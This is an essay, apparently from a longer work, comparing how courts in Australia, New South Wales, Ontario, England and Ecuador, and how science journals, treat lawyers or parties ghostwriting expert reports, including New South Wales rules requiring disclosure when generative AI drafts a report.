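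The statement would not have shown whether Chen or Corrs first thought of the words "almost always". According to the Federal Court of Australia's description, the script covered how ChinaDirect finds suppliers, checks samples and manages orders, but not whether customers keep supplier lists secret. That part of the report probably came from the calls. To trace its origin, the court would have needed notes of what each person said, which is why the trial judge wanted oral advice recorded.

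Notes like these are expensive, and solicitors who had to disclose them might stay out of the drafting altogether, which has drawbacks too. Justice Lindgren, who wanted lawyers to help experts with form but not substance, complained in 2003 that some lawyers had sent an initial letter and then left the expert to write the report alone. He thought they might have done so to avoid any suggestion of improper influence. Many of the reports made no systematic attempt to meet the legal tests for admitting expert opinion.

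The appeal judges had good grounds for refusing to make lawyers hand over all their correspondence, much of which may be privileged. They had a weaker case against requiring a sentence or two about who drafted what, which would take very little work by comparison. Their remarks about expense concerned the timing of instructions, and they identified no burden in a short statement. They pointed out only that no existing rule required one, which was a good reason not to punish Chen and New Aim for leaving it out.

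Without such a requirement, a court has to rely on the opposing party to discover that solicitors drafted a report. In New Aim, the opposing party asked for the drafts and was refused, then noticed a one-day gap between two dates. Its barrister might never have asked who wrote the report if Corrs had finalised its questions two weeks earlier.

### The retrial and the second appeal

The appeal judges sent the case back mainly because of a different error. Justice McElwaine had focused on where Leung stored the suppliers' details rather than on whether the details themselves were confidential.

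Another judge dismissed New Aim's claims in July 2025. According to Mondaq's *New Aim misses the mark*, her reasons included expert evidence that the industry did not treat the identity of past suppliers as confidential. New Aim appealed again, and in *New Aim Pty Ltd v Leung*, Moshinsky, Thawley and Button (2026) found that Leung had misused confidential information about the 17 suppliers, all of them current. Two New Aim executives had given evidence about those suppliers.

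By then nobody disputed that online retailers generally protect their suppliers' details. That is close to the claim in paragraph 58, so the opinion Corrs worded for Chen seems to have been broadly right. She might still have put it less strongly if she had written it herself.

### New South Wales requires disclosure when AI does the drafting

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, the state's highest court, has much stricter rules for reports drafted with generative AI. Under its practice note SC Gen 23, which took effect on 3 February 2025, nobody may use generative AI to draft or prepare any part of an expert report without the court's permission. An application for permission must identify the program and its version, the proposed use and its benefit, and any documents that the expert or lawyers plan to enter into the program. The full text is in the NSW Government's *Government Gazette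 of the State of New South Wales* (2025).

An expert who gets permission must then:

- disclose in the report which parts the AI prepared or contributed to, and which program and version it was;
- keep a record of how they used it, including any prompts and settings, and attach this to the report unless the court excuses them;
- identify and attach any professional code that governs the use of AI in their field.

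The practice note gives examples of uses that might qualify, such as analysing sound or video, searching very large data sets, and statistical work. The rule does not cover tools that only correct spelling or grammar, translate, transcribe or help with formatting. In certain professional negligence and workplace injury cases, a party seeks permission at the first procedural hearing, instead of before the drafting, to rely on the report.

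The court is even stricter about ordinary witness statements. AI must not generate their content or rephrase a witness's evidence, because a statement should contain the witness's own knowledge. The section on experts begins with a reminder that a report must state the expert's opinion and reasoning.

The practice note also lists more practical dangers. AI programs may invent plausible sources, or rely on data that is biased, out of date or irrelevant to Australia. Confidential or privileged material typed into a public chatbot may reach other users. In December 2024, *‘Not a substitute’* (Neilson, 2024) reported that Chief Justice Andrew Bell wanted to keep inaccuracy and "laziness" out of the legal profession.

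By June 2026, six other New South Wales courts and tribunals had adopted the rule, but it may change. Chief Justice Bell (2025) invited lawyers to comment on it in November 2025, in *Statement regarding use of Gen AI*. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of Australian court guidance by the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, still described it as under review in June 2026. The rule does not bind the Federal Court, which has its own practice note on generative AI.

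An expert with a script like Chen's could therefore have very different duties depending on whether a chatbot or her solicitors turned it into a report. In the New South Wales Supreme Court, she would need permission before using a chatbot for this, and would then normally have to identify the paragraphs involved and attach her prompts. If her solicitors did the same work, she would have no legal duty to mention it under the appeal judges' approach in New Aim.

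There are good reasons for some of this difference. A solicitor owes professional duties to the court and is much less likely than a chatbot to invent a source by accident. But a solicitor also has a client who wants a particular answer, and an expert can too easily accept a fluent sentence from either. The reasons for telling the reader who wrote paragraph 58 would therefore be much the same if a chatbot had drafted it.

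Unlike Justice McElwaine's rule, the practice note lets the court excuse an expert from attaching the record of prompts if it is too long or unnecessary. The expert must still disclose which parts of the report involved AI.

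## Ontario and England: reviewing drafts and influencing experts

In Moore v. Getahun (2014), some years before New Aim v Leung, an Ontario trial judge held that lawyers must stop discussing draft reports with experts. The Court of Appeal overruled her on that point in January 2015 and also decided when an opposing party may see the drafts.

The case arose from a motorcycle accident described in York University's *Judge Raises Questions About the Neutrality of Expert Witnesses* (2014). In November 2005, Blake Moore was doing tricks in a parking lot when he lost control and hit a parked Hummer at about 50 km per hour. Dr. Tajedin Getahun partly realigned the bones in his right wrist and put the lower arm in a full cast. Moore then developed compartment syndrome, a dangerous build-up of pressure in the muscles. Surgeons at another hospital saved the arm, but it never fully recovered. Moore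 sued Getahun over the treatment.

Getahun's lawyers called Ronald Taylor, a retired orthopedic surgeon who thought the full cast had been proper. According to Mondaq's *Ontario Superior Court of Justice Stifles Discussion Between Counsel and Expert*, Moore's lawyer looked through Taylor's file while Taylor was testifying and found notes of a 90-minute phone call in which defence counsel had gone through his draft report and suggested changes. Taylor told the court he had been happy with his draft but had made "the corrections over the phone".

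Justice Janet Wilson ordered him to produce the drafts. Aird & Berlis' *Energy Bulletin* (2014) reported that she found "content helpful to the plaintiff" had been deleted or modified, and that counsel's suggestions had "certainly shaped" the opinion. She held that meetings to review and shape a draft were "no longer acceptable". If counsel wanted clarification after the expert submitted the final report, she said, they should ask in writing and disclose the request to the other side.

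Justice Wilson relied on Ontario's 2010 changes to its rules on experts, which she read as an attempt to end the "hired gun approach" to expert evidence. The new rules required experts to disclose their instructions. Mondaq suggests that lawyers had responded by dealing with experts over the phone, apparently to avoid having written instructions to disclose. US rule-makers had cited similar habits as a reason for keeping drafts private, but Justice Wilson wanted the conversations to stop.

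She nevertheless found Taylor neutral and helpful. She objected to the practice but did not treat it as proof that he was biased. She ruled for Moore because she concluded that Getahun should have used splints or a split cast and warned him about compartment syndrome.

### Why the Court of Appeal allowed private consultation

The ruling alarmed lawyers across the province. A group of medical litigators, some of whom represented patients and others doctors, announced that they would keep reviewing drafts. Six organisations of lawyers and experts joined the appeal to argue against the ruling.

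Justice Sharpe, writing for a unanimous court, agreed with them. He held that the 2010 changes clarified experts' existing duties and did not create a new role for them. McCague Borlack's *Ontario Court of Appeal releases decision regarding Communications between Counsel and Expert* (2015) quotes the passages in which he listed what lawyers need to explain to experts. Experts should set out the facts and assumptions behind an opinion, keep to their own field, and leave the final decision to the court. They also need to understand that the legal burden of proof differs from scientific certainty. A surgeon who thinks a cast probably caused an injury might write that the cause is unproven, although a civil court only needs to know whether the cast more likely than not caused it.

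He also thought that leaving experts to themselves, or documenting every change in a formal written exchange, would add delay and cost to a system that already had too much of both. As York University's *Lawyers Can Help Shape Expert Reports* (2015) explains, he relied on three existing protections against improper influence: lawyers' professional rules, the ethical standards of experts' own professions, and cross-examination. He acknowledged that consultation "entails a risk of loss of objectivity on the part of the expert", as quoted in Miller Thomson's *Ghost Writing in Medical Reports*.

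The court then held that privilege covers draft reports and notes of consultations between counsel and experts, even if the expert later testifies. Making them automatically available would "inhibit careful preparation". But BLG's *Moore v Getahun* (2015) notes that this privilege does not shield improper conduct. A party can obtain the drafts and notes if it has "a factual foundation to support a reasonable suspicion that counsel improperly influenced the expert". Evidence of a 90-minute call "plainly" did not meet this standard, so Justice Wilson should not have ordered Taylor to produce his drafts.

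Getahun still lost, because the appeal judges concluded that the trial judge's errors had not affected the result. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal in September 2015.

Justice Sharpe made a strong case for letting lawyers talk to experts. A report that ignores the legal question is of little use to a judge, and the expert may not know what the question is. His case for keeping those conversations private was narrower, and rested on the burden of documenting every change and the chilling effect of handing over drafts. Neither is a strong reason to leave out a sentence in the report saying that counsel reviewed a draft and suggested changes to certain sections.

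### How an opponent could find grounds for suspicion

Moore's lawyer knew far more than an opponent usually would, because he had notes showing the length of the call and Taylor's own account of making corrections during it. If that was not enough, an opponent evidently needs some sign of what counsel said, and that would be in the privileged notes and drafts. Under the Court of Appeal's test, nobody outside the defence would have learned that Taylor removed or changed material helpful to Moore because of counsel's suggestions.

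Even with the drafts, the judges disagreed about counsel's influence. Justice Wilson thought the drafts showed that counsel had shaped the opinion. Justice Sharpe found no evidence that counsel or Taylor had done anything improper, and he thought the report expressed Taylor's own unbiased view. An expert may delete a helpful passage because it is wrong or because a lawyer dislikes it, and the drafts look the same in either case. Some experts also overwrite their drafts, so there may be no earlier version to compare.

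A later case shows that an odd fact may do little to help a party obtain privileged documents. Nigro (2023), in *Underlying Suspicions Not Always Enough to Waive Litigation Privilege*, describes Salamaszynski v Michael Garron Hospital, a lawsuit against a Toronto hospital over the care of a patient who died. The defence had asked its expert, Dr. Karbi, to assume that the patient told the emergency doctor his constant chest pain had started at 5 a.m. No record of the visit mentioned this. The defence said the emergency doctor remembered it, but the plaintiffs said the assumption contradicted her earlier testimony. They suspected coaching and asked for the letter of instruction, the emails and any notes of conversations about the assumption.

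Justice Jolly refused. The plaintiffs had evidence that the doctor's story had changed, but none that counsel had improperly influenced Karbi, who had stated the assumption in his report and taken no position on whether it was true. The result was sensible because the plaintiffs knew which fact to challenge and could question the doctor about it at trial. They could do so only because Ontario requires experts to disclose their assumptions. If counsel had persuaded Karbi to express his conclusion more firmly, the report might not have shown it.

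In a 2025 Ontario ruling published by Canadian Lawyer, a lawyer cross-examining an expert named Bennett asked whether he had written his report himself. Bennett answered, "I was helped with it a little bit," and accepted that not all the words were his. The court held that Rule 33.06, which covers medical examination reports, requires the expert to be the report's sole writer. This is hard to reconcile with Moore, which allows lawyers to suggest changes, unless suggesting words for an expert to consider differs from writing them.

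In the same ruling, the court identified a weakness in relying on cross-examination. It observed that parties depend heavily on expert reports in settlement talks and that many cases end because of them. If a case settles, nobody questions the expert in court, and a party who accepted less money because of a damaging report may never find out who wrote it.

Some parties try to prevent ghostwriting beforehand. The Ontario Bar Association's *Courts Wary of “Ghostwritten” Expert Reports* describes a plaintiff who would agree to medical examinations by the defendant's experts only if each examining doctor personally reviewed the records and wrote the report. The defendant took offence at the suggestion of misconduct. Asking who wrote a report would be easier if every expert routinely had to answer that question.

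Other Canadian courts may allow opponents more disclosure. According to Mondaq's *Experts in the East*, Nova Scotia had a practice of wider disclosure, which might conflict with Moore's restrictive approach.

### England: independence in form and content

The Ontario judges drew partly on English authority. PCK's *Moore v Getahun, 2015 ONCA 55* notes that they referred to patent cases, which are so technical that experts "require a high level of instruction by the lawyers". But Lord Wilberforce's rule in Whitehouse v Jordan, which Justice McElwaine considered in New Aim, sounds closer to Justice Wilson's view. It requires expert evidence to be, and be seen to be, "uninfluenced as to form or content by the exigencies of litigation". Justice Cresswell made this the first duty in his list of experts' responsibilities in The Ikarian Reefer, a 1993 shipping case. English judges still quote it,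 as Fontaine did in *Patricia Andrews and Ors v Kronospan Limited* (2022).

In English practice, solicitors may suggest clearer wording for an expert's report. The Ministry of Justice practice direction leaves out the words "form or content". Taken literally, the word "form" would stop a solicitor from suggesting even a clearer heading.

Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules deals with influence on experts mainly by requiring them to summarise their instructions in the report. The practice direction also requires the report to include the facts that matter to the opinion and any literature or other material the expert relied on. An expert whose view changes on an important point after producing a report must tell all the parties without delay. As of July 2026, the ministry had last updated the practice direction in October 2023.

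Under these rules, the engineer in the crane case would have to report an instruction to assume that the operator was properly trained. She might not have to mention a solicitor's suggestion to replace "possibly" with "probably", because the rule covers instructions "on the basis of which the report was written", and a comment on a finished draft may not count as one.

The English test for looking behind that summary is easier to meet than Ontario's in one way, because an innocent omission is enough, without any suspicion of improper influence. But the test applies only to instructions, and even an opponent who meets it may cross-examine the expert about them only if the court thinks this is in the interests of justice.

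### Dana: experts who dealt directly with the client

Dana UK Axle v Freudenberg FST concerned rubber and metal seals that kept oil inside the rear axles of Jaguar Land Rover vehicles. Freudenberg made the seals and Dana fitted them. About 0.1% of such seals normally fail, but from late 2013 the failure rate rose to roughly 5% over four years, with spikes of up to 17%. Dana sued for the £11.2 million it had paid Jaguar Land Rover in warranty claims. Freudenberg denied that its seals were to blame and relied on three technical experts.

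Their reports had already caused trouble before the trial. Fenwick Elliott's *Dana UK Axle Ltd v Freudenberg FST GmbH* mentions undisclosed site visits and a cited analysis that did not exist. The judge's final judgment records that on the first day of the trial, in May 2021, she ordered Freudenberg's solicitors, Fladgate, to identify all the documents and information available to the experts (Smith, in *Dana UK Axle Ltd v Freudenberg Fst GmbH*, 2021). Five days later a Fladgate partner explained that the experts had been dealing directly with Freudenberg's staff, without a solicitor present and without taking notes. The firm reviewed about 2,500 documents and handed over another 175.

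Dana's barrister called this an "uncontrolled and unsupervised free flow of information". It had continued while the opposing experts were preparing a joint statement. On the seventh day he applied to exclude all of Freudenberg's technical expert evidence, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed. Freshfields' *Avoiding own goals in UK litigation* quotes her finding that the breaches were "serious and unexplained".

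An expert needs information from a seal's manufacturer to explain why the seal failed. But Freudenberg had given its experts technical input at every stage without telling Dana, so Dana's own experts could not examine that input. The reports also lacked the required statements that the experts understood their duty to the court. Freudenberg's barrister told the judge that, as far as Fladgate knew, nobody had warned the experts or the company's staff that their way of communicating broke the rules.

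The judge was "extremely surprised, to say the least" that Fladgate had failed to supervise the experts or, apparently, to explain their duties to them. The complaint in Moore was that a lawyer was too involved in an expert's report, whereas the lawyers in Dana left the expert and the client to deal with each other alone, with worse results. Dana is therefore the closer parallel to an AI evaluation, in which the developer's own staff usually supply the information and comment on the results.

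Freudenberg had also broken conditions in an earlier court order about its experts, but the judge held that the other breaches alone would have justified excluding the experts. She did not need to find that their opinions were wrong. Henderson Chambers' *Judgment* (2021) reported that Dana won in full. Freudenberg might have lost anyway, because it had never offered its own explanation for the failures, but the exclusion left it with no technical expert to answer Dana's.

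### Why lawyers must stay out of joint statements

English courts can direct opposing experts to meet and then write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree, with brief reasons. Lawyers may not attend the meeting unless the court orders it or the parties and experts all agree. The experts do not need their clients' permission to sign the statement.

The rules on drafting an experts' joint statement are stricter than those for an ordinary report. The guide of the Technology and Construction Court, which hears cases like Dana, states that legal advisers "must not be involved in either negotiating or drafting" the statement, though they may help identify the issues it should cover. They may ask for a change only in exceptional circumstances, where they have serious concerns that the statement could mislead the court, and must then raise the point with all the experts involved. The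 White Book, a standard commentary on English civil procedure, treats this guidance as useful in other courts too.

In BDW v Integral Geotechnique (2018), an expert revealed under cross-examination that he had sent a draft joint statement to his side's solicitors and made some changes after they replied. The judge called this a "serious transgression" but imposed no penalty. The expert had not known it was wrong, and there was no sign that he had significantly changed his opinion.

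Andrews v Kronospan (2022) involved much more contact. The claimants were 159 residents of Chirk, in Wrexham, who complained of dust, noise and smells from Kronospan's wood-processing plant. In May 2021 their dust expert, Nigel Gibson, began working on a joint statement with Kronospan's expert, Hugh Datson. Gibson repeatedly sent drafts to the claimants' solicitors without telling Datson. In one email he wrote, "Perhaps you would like to comment" on the draft "before I send it back to HD".

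The solicitors made 68 comments. Most concerned typing errors and formatting, but the claimants accepted that at least 16 were advice or suggestions on content. In one email, for example, the solicitors suggested that Gibson explain why residents had not complained more often, and named claimants whose witness statements gave reasons. They also proposed that he "unpick" five points behind one of Datson's conclusions. In November Gibson opened the draft with a note he had prepared for a meeting with the claimants' barrister. A solicitor asked him to take the note out, and Datson never saw it.

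Kronospan's solicitors learned of the contact through letters the two sides began exchanging that month. The claimants' side at first gave the impression that the contact had only just started, and revealed its full extent only on 24 December, after persistent questions. By the time of the hearing, the claimants admitted a serious breach but argued that losing Gibson would be disproportionate. He had worked on the case for more than three years, at a cost of about £255,000, and Kronospan could now question him about the comments at trial.

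Senior Master Fontaine, the judge managing the case, revoked permission to use Gibson anyway. The claimants said he had changed his position only on whether the number of claimants matched the number of complaints. Kronospan could not check this, and neither could Fontaine, because Gibson gave the court no evidence about his conduct. She held that a change of opinion was only one factor to consider. She was most troubled that he seemed to regard himself as the claimants' advocate. The court had let them use him on the understanding that he would act independently, and she no longer had confidence that he would.

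She allowed the claimants to find new experts because the court had not yet set a trial date. She wrote that the claimants would have had no expert evidence if the contact had emerged only in cross-examination.

Much of what the solicitors wrote to Gibson would have been ordinary as comments on his own report. A solicitor may tell an expert that a report fails to answer the other side's argument, and everyone who reads that report knows which side commissioned it. But a joint statement is supposed to record what two experts concluded after talking to each other. If a lawyer secretly helps one of them, the other is unknowingly negotiating with the opposing side's lawyers. The judge may also accept the agreed points without further testing, so a concession that a lawyer removed or reworded could go unnoticed.

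The ban does the parties fairly little harm. An agreement between the experts binds the parties only if they expressly accept it, and a lawyer who spots a serious error can still point it out to both experts. The judge in BDW wanted any such correction to happen "in the open", where the trial judge could see it. Fontaine added that the court and the public need confidence in the process, especially when the evidence is so technical that the court depends heavily on the experts.

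Ontario may adopt something similar. The Civil Rules Review Working Group's *Civil Rules Review Final Policy Report* (October 2025) proposed a broad overhaul of civil procedure. According to Lerners' *Ontario Civil Rules Review* (2026), experts in cases heading for a full trial would normally meet without lawyers or clients and write a joint report, although the lawyers would set the agenda. Many lawyers had opposed requiring such meetings in every case, partly because of cost and loss of control.

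The proposals would also require experts to give the sources of their assumptions in their own reports and to disclose there any relationships that might affect their independence. Experts would swear to their duty to the court, and an expert found twice to have breached it would be barred from future cases in the Superior Court. Lerners' summary does not mention a requirement to say who helped draft a report.

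Ontario plans to introduce the reforms in stages. In May 2026 the province's attorney general and its former chief justice listed the changes they expected that year (Downey and Morawetz, *Statement*, 2026). The list did not include any changes to expert evidence.

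## Ecuador: a court's neutral expert whose report was written by one side

The experts in the cases discussed so far worked openly for one side. In an Ecuadorian pollution case, Richard Cabrera was the court's own expert and had sworn to be impartial. He signed a report even though one side's lawyers and consultants had written almost all of it.

The case was about oil drilling in the Amazon, where residents accused Texaco of polluting the jungle between 1964 and 1992 (Claims Journal, 2013). Chevron bought Texaco in 2001, and two years later the residents sued Chevron in the town of Lago Agrio. An American lawyer, Steven Donziger, ran their case with an Ecuadorian colleague, Pablo Fajardo. Chevron later sued Donziger in New York, and Judge Lewis Kaplan's ruling in that case, *Chevron Corporation v. Donziger et al* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2014), gives the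 fullest account of Cabrera's report.

### How the plaintiffs chose the court's expert

At first, each side's experts inspected drilling sites, and "settling experts" appointed by the court could resolve their disagreements. The inspections were slow, expensive and risky for the plaintiffs. In February 2006 the settling experts reported that Texaco had fully cleaned up a site where the plaintiffs had hoped to prove it had not. The plaintiffs wanted to cancel their remaining inspections and have a single "global expert" assess all the damage.

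Donziger had doubts about this plan because the judge would choose the expert. "We will have no control," he wrote in his notebook. Kaplan found that the plaintiffs' team got control by threatening the judge, Yánez, who had been accused of trading court jobs for sex. The team drafted a misconduct complaint against Yánez and let him know they might file it. He then cancelled the inspections. Donziger denied making any threat, but Kaplan did not believe him, because Donziger's notebook and an email to a colleague described the plan to threaten Yánez.

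Donziger wanted an expert who would "totally play ball with us" while appearing to work for the court. He preferred an engineer named Fernando Reyes, but Yánez felt bound by an earlier agreement to pick someone who had already served as an expert in the case. Cabrera had been a settling expert, and Reyes introduced him to Donziger. Yánez appointed Cabrera on 19 March 2007.

### Planning and writing the report

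Sixteen days before his appointment, Cabrera attended a planning meeting with the plaintiffs' lawyers and consultants. A documentary crew that Donziger had recruited filmed parts of it. Ann Maest, an American scientist, asked whether the expert alone would prepare the final report. Fajardo replied that the expert would sign and review it, but that everyone on the team had to contribute. "But not Chevron," Maest said, and people laughed.

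Two days after the appointment, Fajardo sent Donziger a draft work plan that gave most of the tasks to the plaintiffs' team. The last task was to submit the report to the court, followed by the words "Everyone silent".

Cabrera took his oath in June and promised "complete impartiality and independence" from both parties. The plaintiffs paid him some fees openly, with the court's approval. They also put $120,000 into what they called in emails a secret account, and much of it went to Cabrera. They bought him life insurance and found him a secretary, who was the girlfriend of one of their lawyers. In emails they called the judge "the cook" and Cabrera "the waiter". Donziger later could not recall Cabrera sampling any site that the plaintiffs had not recommended.

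In August 2007 the team hired Stratus Consulting, an environmental firm in Colorado where Maest also worked. In January 2008 its executive vice president, Douglas Beltman, sent Donziger an outline of the report. Over the next two months, Beltman and his colleagues wrote most of the text in English, in the first person, as if Cabrera were the author. Translators then put it into Spanish.

The report had 21 annexes, and the team put the names of Cabrera's supposedly independent assistants on annexes that Stratus or its subcontractors had written. One annex was a paper on the toxic effects of crude oil by Richard Clapp, an expert the plaintiffs had hired, but it appeared under someone else's name. When Clapp later planned to reuse the paper, Beltman warned Donziger that it must not go into the Congressional Record as Clapp's work.

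Cabrera filed the report on 1 April 2008 and put the damages at $16.3 billion. All the damages figures came unchanged from Stratus's drafts. Donziger had reviewed every part of the report, but Kaplan found no evidence that Cabrera had done so.

### Consultants who criticised their own report

The plaintiffs' team told the press that an independent expert had found Chevron liable for up to $16 billion. Within a day of the filing, Beltman sent Donziger a list of Stratus's next tasks. Stratus would help write the plaintiffs' comments on the report and a reply to the criticisms it expected from Chevron. Fajardo asked his colleagues to all say publicly that the report was good but incomplete and that they were not happy with it.

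In September 2008 Chevron asked the court to strike out the report and accused Cabrera of working with the plaintiffs. A day later the plaintiffs filed the comments that Stratus had helped write, complaining that Cabrera's omissions broadly favoured Chevron. Cabrera then told the court that the dissatisfaction on both sides was "clear evidence of my impartiality". In November he issued a supplement, which Stratus and the plaintiffs' team had also written, accepting some of the plaintiffs' criticisms and adding $11 billion to the damages.

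Anyone reading the court file would have seen a neutral expert who, after criticism from both sides, had reconsidered his report and conceded a few points. The comments helped the plaintiffs by making Cabrera look independent and by giving him a reason to raise the figure.

### How the evidence came out

Chevron had complained about Cabrera since his appointment, but the Ecuadorian court did little more than remind him of his duties. The proof that one side had written his report came from the United States, where courts could order the consultants and film-makers to hand over their records.

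The documentary, *Crude*, came out in January 2009. One scene showed a member of Cabrera's supposedly neutral staff working with the plaintiffs' lawyers. Fajardo begged the film-makers to remove him, warning that "we could lose everything". They cut him from the DVD but not from the version on Netflix, and someone at Chevron noticed.

A federal law, Section 1782, lets a party to a foreign case seek evidence from people in the United States. Chevron used it against Stratus in December 2009, pointing to similarities between Cabrera's report and documents by people who worked with the firm. Donziger assured Jeffrey Shinder, a lawyer he wanted to fight the request, that Cabrera was independent. Shinder then interviewed Beltman, who admitted after nearly two hours that Stratus had written significant parts of the report. He added that Stratus had also written the comments on it and Cabrera's responses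 to them. Shinder's firm withdrew from the case. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers in Ecuador wrote to colleagues that "all of us, your attorneys, might go to jail".

Stratus eventually had to produce its documents. Kaplan also ordered the director of *Crude* to hand over about 600 hours of unused footage, including the planning meeting with Cabrera. Under another order, Donziger had to produce his emails and other papers.

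As the evidence emerged, the plaintiffs' team disclosed a little of what had happened. Fajardo signed a declaration for the US courts stating that both sides had been free to give Cabrera material and that he had done so. One of the plaintiffs' own American lawyers thought the draft "misleading at best" because it left out the documents from Stratus. In June 2010 the team went further and told the Ecuadorian court that they had given Cabrera proposed findings and valuations, but still did not mention writing the report. These statements did disclose outside help, but they would have led a reader to imagine an expert weighing submissions from the parties.

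### From the report to the judgment

The Lago Agrio court ruled against Chevron in February 2011. It awarded $8.646 billion, to be doubled unless Chevron publicly apologised within 15 days, which Chevron did not do. Judge Zambrano wrote that he had not taken Cabrera's report into account.

In *Appendices to Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2014), Kaplan rejected that disclaimer, mainly because of the number of waste pits used to calculate the award. The largest part of the award, $5.4 billion, was for cleaning the soil around the pits. The calculation assumed 880 pits with 8,400 cubic metres of soil to clean at each, or about 7.4 million cubic metres in all. Ten per cent more pits would have added about $540 million.

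Cabrera's report listed 916 pits. Of these, 36 had belonged to Ecuador's state oil company or needed no cleaning, which leaves 880. The Ecuadorian court said its count of 880 came from aerial photographs in the file. But an expert on aerial images testified that two people could not have independently reached the same count from such poor scans. Some of the "pits" marked in Cabrera's report were trees or storage tanks. Kaplan noted a gap in this argument, because Chevron had not called anyone who had searched the whole court file for another source of the number. The defendants offered no other source except Zambrano's claim that he had counted the pits himself.

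Kaplan also traced a $150 million award for drinking water to the report, but he rejected some of Chevron's other comparisons. Chevron argued, for example, that the court had copied eight categories of damages from Cabrera's report, which contained only seven.

Kaplan found that the plaintiffs' team had also written most or all of the judgment and had promised Zambrano $500,000 to sign it. That finding relied partly on testimony from Alberto Guerra, a former judge whose credibility Kaplan called less than impeccable, though other evidence supported Guerra's account. Kaplan barred Donziger and two of the plaintiffs from enforcing the judgment in the United States or profiting from it. He did not decide whether Texaco had polluted the Amazon.

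JURIST's *Federal appeals court rules for Chevron in Ecuador pollution case* (2016) reported that the appeal court upheld the ruling in August 2016. Chevron's *U.S. Appeals Court Affirms RICO Judgment Against Lawyer Behind Fraudulent Ecuador Lawsuit* (2016) quotes the appeal judges describing "a parade of corrupt actions" by the plaintiffs' lawyers. An appeal court normally accepts a trial judge's findings of fact, even if it might have found differently. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* suggests that this deference explains much of the result, so the appeal ruling adds less independent support for the facts than it may seem to.

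Beltman and Maest had disavowed all their findings in 2013, when Chevron settled its claims against Stratus. "I deeply regret that I allowed myself and my company to be used," Beltman wrote in a statement published in Fortune's *Experts for Ecuadorian plaintiffs suing Chevron disavow all their scientific findings* (2013). The plaintiffs' side replied that the settlement restricted what Stratus could say publicly about the report and barred it for 20 years from environmental consulting that might involve Chevron. Legal Newsline's *Experts for Ecuadorian plaintiffs suing Chevron disavow their findings* also quotes the plaintiffs' side as saying that Stratus had earlier stood by its science. A disavowal on those terms is weak evidence that the science was wrong. The evidence about who wrote the report is much stronger. It includes emails and drafts from the time and Donziger's admission that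 Cabrera adopted Stratus's text "pretty much verbatim".

### The defence of local practice

By the time of the New York trial, Donziger accepted that Stratus had written most of the report but argued that Ecuadorian law and custom allowed it. He had made the argument more fully in a 2010 letter to fellow lawyers, which he apparently never sent. He wrote that court-appointed experts, including some appointed at Chevron's request, had worked closely with the parties for years with the court's knowledge. He also wrote that the plaintiffs had asked for the global expert and were paying him, that Chevron had boycotted the process, and that the court had ordered both sides to give Cabrera material. He considered the report's information sound and said the extra payments were a way to keep Cabrera working when the court was paralysed.

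Parts of this defence were true. The Ecuadorian court knew that the plaintiffs wanted Cabrera, because they had lobbied for him in private. Kaplan also accepted that both sides had publicly used the word "independent" for experts they had chosen and paid.

But he found no comparable practice, and added that if other court experts had done the same, they had been wrong too. He also asked why the team had hidden Stratus's role if it was allowed. That point is weaker than it sounds, because lawyers often keep permitted drafting private, and US rules let them do so with the experts they hire. However, Cabrera went beyond silence when he told the Ecuadorian court in February 2009 that he had completed the entire investigation "personally".

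An order from the Ecuadorian court is more direct evidence against the defence. In October 2007 the court told Cabrera that he "must personally prepare" the report, and a general custom could hardly override an instruction about this particular report. The defendants' own expert on Ecuadorian law testified that a court-appointed expert who used other people's information without acknowledging it would be lying and could face prosecution. Donziger had conceded in the unsent letter that, on the traditional view of Ecuadorian law, Cabrera had violated his duties to the court.

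### Why it mattered that Cabrera claimed to be neutral

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York said that lawyers may work with their own experts because everyone knows who chose and paid them, and can allow for the bias. Nobody could do that with Cabrera's report, because it was presented as his independent work. Kaplan held that presenting it that way was fraud even without the bribery.

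He relied on Hazel-Atlas v. Hartford-Empire, a 1944 US Supreme Court case. Hartford had written an article praising its own invention, arranged for a supposedly disinterested expert to sign it, and used it to help obtain a patent. The article would have been little more than an advertisement if Hartford had signed it. Hartford later won a lawsuit over the patent after drawing an appeal court's attention to the article, and the Supreme Court had that judgment set aside.

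Cabrera's claim to be neutral misled people outside the Lago Agrio court. In 2010, after the secret began to come out, the plaintiffs hired new experts to give the court another basis for damages. One took Cabrera's report "at face value" as a starting point. Another used its cost figures, believing that a neutral expert had written it. That April, Ecuadorian prosecutors cited the report when they accused two former Texaco lawyers of a crime. A court dismissed the charge the following year. The experts and prosecutors would probably have been more careful with the report if its cover had named Stratus.

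A false claim of neutrality also makes it harder for the other side to object. If the plaintiffs had presented Stratus as their own expert, the court could have compared its report with one from Chevron's experts. Because the expert was presented as neutral, Chevron's complaints could look like those of a company that disliked the result, although its suspicions were largely right.

It is harder to say how much the deception affected the Ecuadorian judgment. If Kaplan was right that the plaintiffs' team wrote the judgment, that team knew where the number 880 came from and cannot have believed Cabrera was neutral. The case is better evidence of how a false claim of neutrality misleads outsiders than of how it changes a judge's mind.

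An honest assistance statement in Cabrera's report might have read, "The plaintiffs' consultants, Stratus, drafted this report and calculated the damages." Readers would then have recognised the $16.3 billion as the plaintiffs' claim. The arrangement would still have been improper, because the court had told Cabrera to do the work himself. Stratus could have made the same claim under its own name, and Chevron could have answered it.

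The secrecy hurt the plaintiffs too. Shinder told the New York court he was still bothered that nobody would ever find out whether the residents had a valid claim.

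## Science journals: writing credits and the glyphosate papers

Cabrera's report misled outsiders because they took it for a neutral expert's work. A company can gain a similar advantage from a scientific journal if its staff write an article and university scientists sign it. Editors can't question authors under oath, so they mostly have to take the authors' word about who did the work.

Many journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under the ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these conditions:

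- contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting the data;
- draft the text or review it critically for important intellectual content;
- approve the final version;
- agree to be accountable for the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates any question about its accuracy.

An author therefore does not have to write anything, because critical review is enough to meet the second condition. Writing alone does not make someone an author, so a medical writer who turns a doctor's results into a readable article belongs in the acknowledgements. The authors should specify what the writer did, and one of the committee's sample phrases is "participated in writing or technical editing of the manuscript". The writer should also agree in writing to be named, because readers may take the acknowledgement as an endorsement of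 the findings.

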